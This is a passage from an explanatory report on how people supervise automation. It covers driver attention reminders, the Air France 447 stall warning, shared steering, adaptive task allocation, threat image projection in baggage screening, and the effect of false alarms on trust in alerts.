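The groups are too small to rank the conditions. The 95 percent confidence interval for the overall share runs from about 19 to 39 percent.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to the drivers' expectations. After half an hour of smooth driving, some believed that the car would avoid the obstacle and waited for it to do so. Most of those who crashed in the third experiment said they had realised too late that they had to act. On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. They gave these ratings after the event, so those who crashed might have cited trust as an excuse, but the difference is large and fits what they said in interviews.

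In the second experiment, all 11 drivers who avoided the bag had taken hold of the wheel in the last five seconds, and none of the five who hit it had. Requiring hands on the wheel in the third experiment did not reduce crashes, however. With the rule, 9 of 30 drivers crashed, seven of them with their hands on the wheel, compared with 7 of 30 without it. Drivers in the second experiment had probably reached for the wheel because they understood that they had to act. Once the car required everyone to hold the wheel, hand position was little indication of who understood this.

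The study's abstract overstates the finding that the 21 drivers crashed with their eyes on the obstacle. In the third experiment, 38 percent of the drivers who crashed had looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7 percent of those who didn't crash, so ordinary distraction may have contributed to some of the crashes. Several drivers also said they had not noticed the obstacle from the curve, although they were facing it, so some may have looked at it without seeing it. Victor and colleagues consider this explanation but prefer their own.

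The test track may have made people more passive than they would be on a public road. Two test leaders sat in the car, there was no other traffic, and some participants said hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. The study also had no group that drove without reminders in a car that would not brake, so it can't show how many crashes the reminders prevented. It does show that reminders and explicit training together are not enough for every driver, even when the hazard is as simple as a bag in the road.

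### Air France 447

Pilots can fail to act correctly on a hazard alert too, even when it sounds for almost a minute. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board, and the autopilot disconnected. The final report by BEA, the French air accident investigator, describes what happened next.

The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. The one at the controls pulled the nose up, so the aircraft climbed and lost speed. It was approaching a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. To recover, a pilot has to push the nose down.

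Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a synthetic voice began repeating the word "stall" and continued for 54 seconds. The co-pilot selected full thrust but kept pulling the nose up, and neither pilot ever mentioned the warning. The captain returned just before the warning stopped and did not identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than three minutes later, killing everyone on board.

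The BEA could not establish whether the co-pilots had taken in the warning. An altitude alert had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds, and one co-pilot was preoccupied with calling the captain back, so this could have been another case of the inattentional deafness seen in the flight simulator. But the choice of full thrust suggests that the co-pilot at the controls perceived the warning and either misunderstood it or did not believe it.

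The pilot had several reasons to doubt the stall warning. It had already sounded briefly twice, just after the autopilot disconnected. BEA thinks he may have mistaken the shaking of a stall for a sign that the aircraft was flying too fast. A guidance display also indicated that he should raise the nose. He may have shared a common belief that this type of aircraft could not stall. The flight computers normally prevent stalls, but they stopped doing so when the speed measurements failed. BEA also found that crews in earlier incidents had tended to dismiss the same warning as spurious.

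The warning then became misleading. Once the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the system treated its measurements as invalid and went silent, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning started again. On at least two occasions he seems to have responded by raising the nose, which silenced it. A pilot who judged his actions by whether they stopped the warning would have learned to raise the nose when he needed to lower it.

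Training had not prepared the co-pilots for this either. They had practised stalls in a simulator at low altitude, where they knew the warning was coming and had prepared their response. The investigators' synopsis, quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), cites the crew's "failure to diagnose the stall situation" and the resulting lack of any action that could have saved the aircraft.

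### The argument for recalling attention

The argument that recalling attention makes supervised automation safe depends on five premises. Each assumes that the ones above it hold.

| Premise | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The device detects the lapse and alerts the operator in time | Cameras can't detect daydreaming, and alerts may come too late for a nearby hazard |
| The operator notices the alert and looks at the right thing | Some pilots did not react to an alarm during windshear |
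| The operator understands that the automation won't solve the problem | Victor and colleagues' drivers waited for the car to act |
| The operator chooses the right action | The Air France co-pilot raised the nose |
| The operator has the time and skill to carry it out | Some drivers respond slowly, and steering can stay unsteady after a takeover |

If each of the five premises held in 95 percent of the cases in which the ones above it held, all five would hold in only 77 percent of cases. A reminder can make the first two more likely to hold, but it does much less for the other three. Victor and colleagues' results are good evidence that reminders get drivers to look at the road.

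A defender of reminders can reply that most lapses need no elaborate diagnosis. The driver is reading a message, the traffic ahead slows, and one look up is enough to see that the car needs to brake. Drivers do this every day without automation. Most drivers in Victor and colleagues' study (55 of 76) did avoid the obstacle. In many Tesla crashes, the hazard was visible for several seconds, so a driver who had looked up might well have avoided it.

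Reminders are worth fitting because a driver who never looks up can't respond to anything visible, but that doesn't establish that supervised automation is safe. As Bainbridge's argument implies, better automation leaves the driver mostly with the cases it gets wrong without warning. A hazard that is simple for someone who is driving can confuse someone who expects the car to deal with it. In the second Volvo experiment, the car drifted slowly into the next lane halfway through the drive. Correcting this took only a small turn of the wheel, but 6 of the 16 drivers did nothing.

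Drivers do better when they can tell that a failure is coming. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 people to recognise situations in which an automated system would fail. As a predictable failure approached, they changed where they looked, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than when the failure was unpredictable. The study is small, and 16 of 60 drivers crashed despite Victor and colleagues' training. One difference may be that DeGuzman's drivers could recognise the failure before it happened, while Victor and colleagues' drivers had seen their Volvo perform well for half an hour and had to remember that it would not avoid this obstacle. Victor and colleagues conclude that a car should either not rely on the driver at all or share control throughout, so that the driver never expects it to act alone.

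## Keeping the operator actively involved

Victor and colleagues recommend that the driver and the car share control throughout, which means the car has to leave the driver part of the work. People have to look at the road to steer, so a car that leaves them some of the steering should need fewer reminders. Engineers in other fields have tried related ideas, such as handing a task back to the operator for ten minutes or planting fake dangers among the real ones.

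The work helps only if doing it requires the operator to watch what they are supposed to be watching. A driver has to see a truck to move over in the lane and give it more room, but can tug the wheel to clear a message without looking at the road. Tugging the wheel is token work, as is writing down instrument readings without noticing them, which Bainbridge's operators did. Pressing a button to approve an AI agent's next step can become token work too. After the Boston trial, David Harkey of IIHS said that drivers who learn that paying attention means "nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do exactly that.

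### Shared steering

Carmakers disagree about what the automation should do when the driver steers. In 2023 and early 2024, Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist kept assisting when the driver steered within the lane, while Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise stopped centring the car. A Tesla driver then had to switch the system on again, but the GM system resumed by itself once the driver returned to the middle of the lane and stopped steering. IIHS's *Partial Driving Automation Safeguards* (2024) warns that systems that switch off when the driver steers may discourage drivers from staying physically engaged. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has criticised Autopilot for resisting manual steering.

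Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 US owners of these four makes online, about 315 for each. All used the automation at least sometimes, and they had to find three items on a picture of the car's display to show they knew it. They then watched three videos of a car of their make driving itself in the left lane of a Virginia highway.

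In one video, the road was clear. In another, the car passed a pickup towing a trailer, with its left wheels on the line between the lanes. In the last, the pickup veered in and out of its lane several times before the car passed it. After each video, owners said whether they would steer and how many hands they would have on the wheel. The table shows the share who said they would have no hands on the wheel.

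| Owners of | Lane centring when the driver steers | Hands-free driving | Clear road | Steady pickup | Weaving pickup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Stops | Not allowed | 7% | 8% | 9% |
| GM | Stops | Allowed on some roads | 9% | 10% | 11% |
| Ford | Stays on | Allowed on some roads | 11% | 7% | 7% |
| Nissan | Stays on | Not allowed | 4% | 4% | 3% |

After adjusting for how often people usually drove hands-free, Mueller and her colleagues found that owners of cars with shared steering were 40 percent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel beside the steady pickup (95% confidence interval 9 to 61) and 48 percent less likely beside the weaving pickup (22 to 67). There was no meaningful difference on the clear road.

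These percentages make the difference sound larger than it is, because few owners in any group chose to have no hands on the wheel. On average across the two makes on each side, 9 percent of owners without shared steering chose this for the steady pickup, compared with 5.5 percent of those with it. For the more alarming weaving pickup, the figures were 10 and 5 percent, so shared steering went with about five more drivers in every hundred holding the wheel.

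The difference in steering is bigger in absolute terms. About 38 percent of owners with shared steering said they would move to one side of the lane when passing the steady pickup, compared with 30 percent of owners without it.

These results are what people said they would do while watching a video at home, and their answers aren't very consistent. About three in ten owners of each make said they drove with both hands off the wheel most or all of the time when using the automation. Yet no more than 11 percent of any group said they would do so on the clear road, where conditions for it were ideal. Some owners probably gave the answer that sounded responsible.

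The cause is also uncertain. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Mueller suggests that drivers may avoid steering because "it's a pain to reactivate the system again and again". But most owners of all four makes believed that their system stayed on when they steered, and the Tesla and GM owners who believed this were wrong. Drivers may well learn to leave the wheel alone without being able to explain what the car does. Just as plausibly, people who like holding the wheel tend to buy Fords and Nissans. A carmaker could separate these explanations by randomly assigning the two versions of the software to otherwise identical cars and recording what the drivers do.

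Keeping the lane centring on doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Some systems resist the driver's steering so hard that drivers complain of having to fight them. Some carmakers reduce the resistance quickly as the driver turns the wheel, but Mueller and her colleagues say nobody yet knows how much resistance feels most cooperative.

### Hands-on and hands-free designs

A hands-on rule is meant to keep the driver ready to steer. Mueller and her colleagues cite several studies in which drivers whose hands were already on the wheel responded sooner and with smaller corrections. They also cite a finding by Larsson, Sander and Seppelt that people who had been driving hands-free drifted farther from the middle of the lane when they intervened. Having hands on the wheel therefore helps if the car suddenly steers the wrong way, but it helps less if the driver doesn't realise that the car needs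 correcting. In Victor and colleagues' third experiment, the hands-on rule did not reduce crashes.

Outside a test track, many drivers don't follow the hands-on rule or don't know it. In the owner survey, 45 percent of Tesla owners and 38 percent of Nissan owners wrongly thought their system let them drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer. Among GM and Ford owners, 59 percent and 46 percent wrongly thought theirs was not designed for extended hands-free driving. The rule made almost no difference to how many owners said they drove hands-free most or all of the time, which was 30 percent for Tesla and GM and 33 percent for Ford and Nissan.

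An earlier IIHS survey, reported in Fleet Management Weekly's *Many people treat partially automated vehicles as self driving*, found that Super Cruise and Autopilot users were more likely than ProPILOT users to do things that took their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. ProPILOT has a hands-on rule, but so does Autopilot, so the rule can't explain the difference by itself. Unlike the other two, ProPILOT lets the driver steer without interrupting the lane centring, so the result fits the case for shared steering. It has the same weakness, though, because different people buy different cars.

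### Lane changes that the driver starts or confirms

Some cars change lanes only when the driver asks, usually with the turn signal. Others propose a lane change and wait for the driver to confirm it, and some change lanes without asking. According to *Most Automaker Partial Automation Driving Systems Need Improvements*, the IIHS ratings treat lane changes as a form of driver involvement.

Starting a lane change keeps the driver usefully involved, because they must first notice a slower car or an approaching exit. Confirming a lane change that the car proposes requires less of them, because the car has already detected the reason and a gap in traffic, and the driver can agree without checking either. The confirmation shows that the driver responded, but not that they looked in the mirror. A car with a driver-monitoring camera could partly solve this by accepting the confirmation only after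 the driver glances at the mirror.

MotorBiscuit quotes IIHS as saying that drivers "overwhelmingly preferred" to start lane changes themselves. That makes them more likely to accept the requirement, but a survey preference is not evidence that the requirement keeps their eyes on the road.

### Handing a task back for a few minutes

*Adaptive task allocation* shifts tasks between the operator and the automation as the work goes on. To counter inattention, the automation briefly hands a task to the operator and then takes it back. Raja Parasuraman's group at the Catholic University of America tested this for the US Navy. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) collects the early results.

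In a simplified flight simulation, participants kept a marker on target and balanced the fuel tanks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. The system missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch. In an earlier experiment, people detected over 75 percent of malfunctions when they monitored the engines without automation, but only about 32 percent of those that the automation missed. Experienced pilots' detection rate fell less, from about 70 percent to 55 percent.

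In the main experiment, 18 non-pilots worked for three half-hour sessions. One group had the automation throughout. Another took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In the third group, people took it over only if they had been detecting fewer than 57 percent of the failures.

All three groups detected about 35 percent of failures in the first 40 minutes. In the first ten minutes after the automation resumed, the two groups that had the manual period detected about 60 percent, compared with about 30 percent for the group without it. The gap narrowed over the next half hour. In another experiment, a second manual period helped keep detection up.

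*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) reported a significant improvement from the same design. If doing a task by hand for ten minutes can double the share of failures that people catch afterwards, that is a large benefit for little manual work. But the study had only 18 people in three groups, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The failures also had to be frequent enough to give a detection rate for every ten minutes, so the task was easier to stay interested in than supervising good automation.

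Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013) later tried to repeat the result in *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*. They tested 60 people on the original simulation and a newer version, and found no significant effect of returning the task to manual control. Mouloua was one of the researchers, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the failure. The study could have missed a small effect, since only one of the five groups went without the manual period, but a doubling in detection should have been hard to miss.

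Research on adaptive automation in general is more favourable. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies and found an average improvement of about 0.30 standard deviations in safety measures such as noticing critical events (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). At that size, the average person using adaptive automation would do better than about 62 percent of those without it. However, many of these systems took work away from people who had too much of it, and the participants' workload fell. A supervisor with too little to do has the opposite problem, so the average is weak evidence on whether handing work back restores attention.

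Timing matters too. In one of the Navy experiments, the automation switched on and off between 3 and 10 times in 20 minutes, and performance got worse as the switches became more frequent, though the analysis was preliminary. Johnson found the weakest benefits when poor performance triggered the change in automation. Operators may see such a change as a reprimand, or they may not expect it.

### Fake threats in airport baggage

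The radar observer's problem is severe for airport screeners because almost no bag contains a bomb. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, searchers miss a larger share of targets when 2 percent of images contain one than when 50 percent do, partly because they become more reluctant to report anything.

*Threat image projection* software merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb with the image of a passenger's bag, matching the colour and brightness of the items around it. According to *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005), a screener who reports the fake threat sees a message that it was fake, and a screener who doesn't respond in time sees a message that they missed one. A message also appears if the screener reports a threat in a bag with no projected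 image.

Screeners therefore have to search the image and can't pass by pressing a button regularly, as the crew at Beresfield could. Many airports also use the results to check individual screeners. Under EU rules, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88 percent of the fake threats. That figure doesn't show how many real threats they would catch, or how many they would have caught without the system.

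Better evidence that planted targets help comes from a laboratory experiment. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among similar shapes. Only 10 percent of the 250 displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays with a planted T, each followed by feedback, significantly raised the share of real targets that students found, with no increase in false reports.

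However, the benefit was narrow. When students searched for both a T and an O, the planted letters mainly helped them find more of whichever letter was planted more often. Eye tracking suggested that the planted letters drew students' eyes toward similar shapes without making them inspect more of the display. The match need not be exact, since an earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues found a benefit when the planted guns and knives differed from the real targets. But planting mostly guns may do little to help airport screeners find an unfamiliar kind of bomb.

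Planted targets also slow the search. Becker and colleagues showed each feedback message for three seconds, so 50 of them added two and a half minutes to roughly 15 minutes of searching, not counting the time spent on the planted displays. Students also took about 8 percent longer to decide that a display was empty. An airport can save time by planting fewer threats, but then screeners see fewer targets, which weakens the reason for planting them.

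Screeners may also learn to spot the fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images, and 34 percent of the images looked wrong. Some showed a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and others a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. Such flaws appeared in 65 percent of the threats projected onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8 percent of those projected into bags.

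Artifacts in the fake images seem to help screeners cheat only a little. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 other screeners on the same images. Threats that lay at an odd angle to the items around them were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not. The researchers estimate that without the odd angles, the airport's screeners would have missed 12.8 percent of the fakes instead of 11.7 percent.

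A baggage screener who sees hundreds of fake threats has no reason to distrust the X-ray machine, because each fake is an item in the bag, not a fault in the machine. Bainbridge's warning about simulated computer failures therefore doesn't apply to baggage screening. Carmakers can't safely use the same method, because a fake steering error on the road would endanger people.

### The objection that involvement defeats the purpose

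People buy partial automation to do less. In Mueller and colleagues' survey, between 66 and 76 percent of each group preferred to let the system handle things on its own, and 13 to 18 percent preferred to be involved in the steering. A carmaker that requires drivers to steer regularly takes away much of what these owners paid for. Some would switch the feature off, and others would buy a different car.

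Letting drivers steer reduces their acceptance of the automation much less than requiring them to steer does. Ford and Nissan owners liked their steering assistance about as much as Tesla and GM owners did, and at least 85 percent of every group wanted the system in their next car. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* reports that drivers appear to prefer features that keep them engaged. Owners who already use the automation are probably a better guide to how drivers would react to extra work, but neither survey suggests that shared steering deters buyers.

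The argument about precision is stronger in a process plant than in a car. If the controller keeps a temperature steadier than any operator can, the plant may lose some product during each period of manual control. Holding the middle of the lane is less clearly an advantage. Between 40 and 56 percent of the owners said that without automation they would keep to one side of their lane when passing the steady pickup. A car that lets them do so holds its position less precisely but leaves more room for the pickup.

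A better argument for systems that switch off when the driver steers is that drivers should always know who is steering. If the car and driver can both steer at once, the driver may think the car has stopped helping and be surprised when it turns the wheel. But the survey suggests that switching off doesn't prevent confusion. Most of the Tesla and GM owners surveyed thought the car was still helping them steer when it had stopped, which is the more dangerous mistake.

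Drivers use automation most on long, straight highways, which limits how involved they can be. Mueller and her colleagues acknowledge that these roads offer little to steer around. The car could hand over all the steering for ten minutes in every ninety, as in the Navy experiments, to give the driver real work. It would need to choose a safe moment, though, because drivers in Merat and colleagues' simulator took more than half a minute to steady their steering. If the car keeps centring itself and only requires regular steering, drivers will contribute nothing but small tugs at the wheel.

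## False alarms and trust in alerts

Airport screeners miss some threats partly because threats are so rare. Rarity also makes automated alerts less reliable. If a device monitors for an event that almost never happens, most of its alerts will be false, and operators who notice this start to respond late or not at all.

### Why most alerts about rare dangers are false

When a danger is present, an alert is a *hit* and silence is a *miss*. When there is no danger, an alert is a *false alarm* and silence is a *correct rejection*. The hit rate h is the share of dangerous moments in which the device gives an alert, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of safe moments in which it gives one.

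An operator who hears an alert wants to know something else, which is how likely the alert is to be true. This is its *positive predictive value*. Suppose the device makes N checks, and the danger is present in a share p of them. The pN dangerous checks produce phN hits, and the (1 − p)N safe ones produce (1 − p)fN false alarms. Dividing the hits by all the alerts gives:

positive predictive value = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

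A good detector might catch 95 percent of dangers and give a false alarm in only 2 percent of safe checks. If the danger is present in one check in 1,000, the share of alerts that are true is 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.01998), or about 4.5 percent, so about 21 of every 22 alerts are false. If the danger is present in one check in 100, about 32 percent of the same detector's alerts are true.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) based the experiments in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* on this effect. Their simulated alarm always had a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 40 percent. Raising the share of faulty products from about 5 percent to 82 percent increased the share of correct alarms from one in ten to nine in ten. A manufacturer therefore can't state how trustworthy its alerts will be without knowing how often the danger occurs where customers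 use the device.

### Where a designer sets the threshold

Most detectors measure something that varies continuously, such as the distance to another aircraft, and the designer chooses the level that triggers an alert. Let P be the probability that the danger is present, given what the sensor has measured. If a miss costs C_M and a false alarm costs C_F, an alert is worth giving whenever:

P × C_M > (1 − P) × C_F

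If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the device should give an alert as soon as the probability of danger exceeds about 0.1 percent. When the danger is rare, the same measurement is more likely to have a harmless cause, so the device needs stronger evidence to reach any given probability.

The table shows the detector described above at three thresholds. It covers a million checks, 1,000 of them made in dangerous conditions, and assumes the bell-shaped curves of signal detection theory, with a d′ of 3.7.

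| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 271 | 999 | 42% |
| Middle | 50 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| Loose | 20 | 49,950 | 1.9% |

Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one adds about 86 false alarms for each miss it avoids, and moving from the middle one to the loose one adds 999. If a false alarm irritates a driver for a moment and a miss may kill someone, even the second trade seems worthwhile. A designer who accepts 50 false alarms for every true one may have calculated correctly.

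But the sums assume that operators answer a true alert just as readily when it comes after 50 false ones.

### How operators respond to unreliable alerts

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, report a preliminary laboratory experiment on how the proportion of true warnings affects response speed. Participants earned bonuses for accuracy on a tracking task and for responding quickly to warnings that appeared during it. They responded quickly when most warnings were true and mostly slowly when few were. At intermediate proportions, responses split into a quick group and a slow one. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, most responses were still quick when 39 percent of warnings were true, but not when 25 percent were.

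The participants' strategies were nearly the best possible for the bonuses on offer. An operator who delays responding to a doubtful warning may therefore be dividing attention sensibly, and telling that operator to try harder would not address the problem.

Other operators answer only some of the alarms. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, which is called *probability matching*. The other 10 percent or so answered all of the alarms or none.

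Probability matching is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75 percent of alarms are true, a person who answers them all is right 75 percent of the time, while a person who answers a random 75 percent is right only 62.5 percent (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues found less matching between how often alarms were right and how often people answered them. Fifty-six students ran a simulated chemical plant with an alarm they could not check. By the second half, students whose alarms were right one time in ten answered about 16 percent of them, while those whose alarms were right at least seven times in ten answered almost all. Of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored nearly every alarm, 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all.

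These response rates are probably lower than those in real plants. The students gained two points for each correct decision and lost two for each wrong one, so they earned the most money by ignoring an alarm that was usually false. Real operators know that ignoring a fire does more harm than checking a false alarm.

Still, the results undermine the designer's calculation. Suppose operators answer 16 percent of alerts at the middle threshold in the table above and half of them at the strict one. They then respond to 15 percent of the dangers under the middle threshold and 36 percent under the strict one, although the strict detector misses five times as many. These response rates are invented, but operators will respond to more dangers under the stricter threshold whenever loosening it lowers their response rate by a larger factor than it raises the detector's hit rate.

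Routine false alarms have also hidden a real fault. In 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into a stopped train that the automatic control system had failed to detect, killing nine people. Ahmadi Rad, Lefsrud and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Factors and Automation-Related Accidents in the Railway Industry*, cite US accident investigators' view that operators couldn't have been expected to foresee the collision, because the system routinely produced so many alarms about failed track circuits. Pilots had similarly learned to dismiss the stall warning that sounded on Air France 447.

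False alarms are only one reason for a weak response, since people can also habituate to an alert that is always true.

### Compliance and reliance

An operator can trust an alerting system in two ways. *Compliance* means acting when it gives an alert, and *reliance* means relaxing when it is silent. Meyer (2001) proposed this distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, after running an experiment. People in the experiment partly adjusted their responses to how valid a warning was, but they kept responding to worthless warnings until the end.

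False alarms seem likely to reduce compliance, and misses to reduce reliance. If danger is present in one check in 1,000, the detector from the first example misses a danger only about once in 20,000 checks. An operator therefore has good reason to relax, even though the detector misses 5 percent of all dangers. A supervisor who relies strongly on the alert is not paying attention to the automation, so a better hazard alert can make an attention reminder more necessary.

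False alarms damage both kinds of trust. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge for failures, which occurred in half of the trials. Some students had no alert, and the others had a spoken alert that was always correct, prone to false alarms, or prone to misses.

| Alert | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Average time to report a failure |
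|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 32 | 0 | 0.88 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 0 | 32 | 1.91 s |

Students with the false-alarm-prone alert took more than twice as long to report a failure as students with no alert, and they were worse at telling failures from normal readings. They also tracked the target less well than students with the perfect alert, even while the alert was silent. This alert never missed a failure, so silence always meant there was none, but the students seem to have kept checking the gauge anyway. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and may conclude that the whole system is bad.

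By contrast, student pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* were more accurate with an alert that gave more false alarms. Twelve pilots had an alert for approaching aircraft that made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in 80 events. Another 12 had one with a lower threshold, which made 4 misses and 16 false alarms. The second group distinguished real conflicts from harmless traffic much better (a d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89), and their tracking error was about 10 percent lower. They were slower to respond under some conditions, which may have given them longer to judge each aircraft's path.

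The size of the difference surprised the researchers, who could not fully explain it. Comparing separate groups of 12 people is also risky. The results conflict less with those from the gauge experiment than they appear to, because the pilots' more alarm-prone system was still right 72 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the students' alert, which also sounded in 72 of 80 trials. A few extra false alarms can be worth the misses they avoid. Neither experiment shows what happens when 95 percent of alerts are false, which is common when the danger is rare.

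### How reliable an aid has to be

In a 2007 review, Wickens and Dixon compared people's performance with and without imperfect automated aids, such as alerts. They found that aids correct less than about 70 percent of the time were more likely to hurt performance than to help it (95 percent confidence interval 63 to 77 percent).

The US Federal Aviation Administration repeated the analysis with a different set of studies and a better measure of how much each aid helped. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) estimated the crossover at 65 percent, with an interval from 39 to 72 percent. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and without them there would be no crossover to estimate.

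A more basic problem is that "reliability" here means the share of all the device's decisions that are correct, including decisions not to alert. By this measure, the detector that is wrong in 21 alerts out of 22 is 98 percent reliable, and a detector that never gives an alert would score 99.9 percent. When the FAA's researchers applied the measure to software that predicts conflicts between aircraft, the software passed the 65 percent mark if they counted all the correct decisions not to alert, and fell below 39 percent if they counted none of them.

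The 70 percent rule therefore helps little with rare dangers. Positive predictive value would be more meaningful to an operator, but Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between it and how much an aid helped. Their studies covered tasks as different as baggage screening and flying drones, and the time and effort needed to check a false alarm vary widely between these tasks.

### Hospital wards and control rooms

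The best-known problem with false alarms is in hospitals, where staff call it *alarm fatigue*. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units at a California hospital for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million alarms, including silent on-screen ones, and about 187 audible alarms per bed per day. They checked 12,671 alarms that had signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89 percent of them false.

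The harm from false alarms is hard to count. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of which ended in death. Reporting was voluntary, so the true number is probably higher. The reports also covered alarms that staff had switched off, had set wrongly or could not hear, so fatigue from false alarms explains only some of the incidents.

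Boston Medical Center reduced alarms on a cardiac ward without buying new equipment. It widened the heart-rate limits that triggered an alarm and replaced warnings that reset themselves with alarms that a nurse had to deal with. Whalen and colleagues reported in 2014 that audible alarms fell by 89 percent and that no missed event harmed a patient. The trial compared one ward before and after the change over a few weeks, long enough to show that the ward became quieter but too short to rule out a rare missed emergency.

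Process plants have tried to limit the number of alarms each operator receives. Under ISA-18.2, a US standard for alarm management, an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes is acceptable, and two is the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood. Before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes.

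By the same measure, a nurse looking after two patients in the California units would hear an average of 2.6 alarms every ten minutes. A locomotive's 60-second vigilance device can produce ten alerts in that time. Each of those needs only a button press, though, while a plant alarm should require the operator to think and act.

These limits protect an operator's time, but they don't ensure that the alarms are true. A plant can meet the limits by removing useful alarms along with useless ones, and an operator who gets six alarms an hour, all false, will still learn to ignore them.

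### Subaru owners and the camera

Drivers get far fewer alerts than nurses, but many still find them annoying. The Subaru owners in the IIHS survey mentioned earlier mostly keep their DriverFocus camera on. Unlike most such cameras in the United States, it also monitors drivers when no automation is steering. Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, report that 44 percent of owners found the alerts annoying and 28 percent found them distracting. Still, 70 percent wanted the system in their next car.

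Of the drivers who used the system, 97 percent had received a distraction alert in the previous 30 days, and 28 percent had received ten or more. Among those who had received an alert, 43 percent said that most or all of their alerts came when they were not distracted. When asked what they had been doing at those times, 52 percent mentioned changing lanes, 37 percent mentioned adjusting or looking at the navigation, radio or climate controls, and 24 percent mentioned looking at the instruments.

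Cox and colleagues classify most of these alerts, except those during lane changes, as correct because a driver who looks at the radio for several seconds is distracted. The owners judged the alerts differently because they thought their glances were harmless, even though the camera may have measured their gaze accurately. Better sensors can't settle that disagreement. Explaining to buyers which behaviors trigger an alert might help, as the researchers suggest, but a driver who understands the rule can still think it too strict.

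Drowsiness alerts seem to have been less accurate. Of the 1,163 drivers who had received one, 81 percent said they had been alerted at least once when they were not drowsy, and 12 percent said they had been alerted when about to fall asleep. Drivers are poor judges of their own sleepiness, so some of the 81 percent may be wrong. But false alarms would be common even with an accurate detector, because drowsiness is rare. A large study of everyday driving, which the survey report cites, found visible drowsiness in less than 2 percent of sampled segments and visible distraction in nearly 52 percent. At those rates, a detector with a hit rate of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent would be right in about 98 percent of its distraction alerts but only about half of its drowsiness alerts.

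The survey probably understates how much the alerts annoy drivers in general. Only 1.7 percent of the owners Subaru invited completed it, and 69 percent of them were over 60, an age group that drives distracted less often and so gets fewer alerts. Among owners who used the system only sometimes or never, 67 percent found the alerts annoying, compared with 41 percent of regular users. Owners who had turned it off in their settings most often cited too many alerts (41 percent) or annoyance (40 percent). Some ships' officers similarly switch off their watch alarms. Drivers who get the most alerts may need them most, but they also have the strongest reason to turn the system off.

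### Remedies and what they give up

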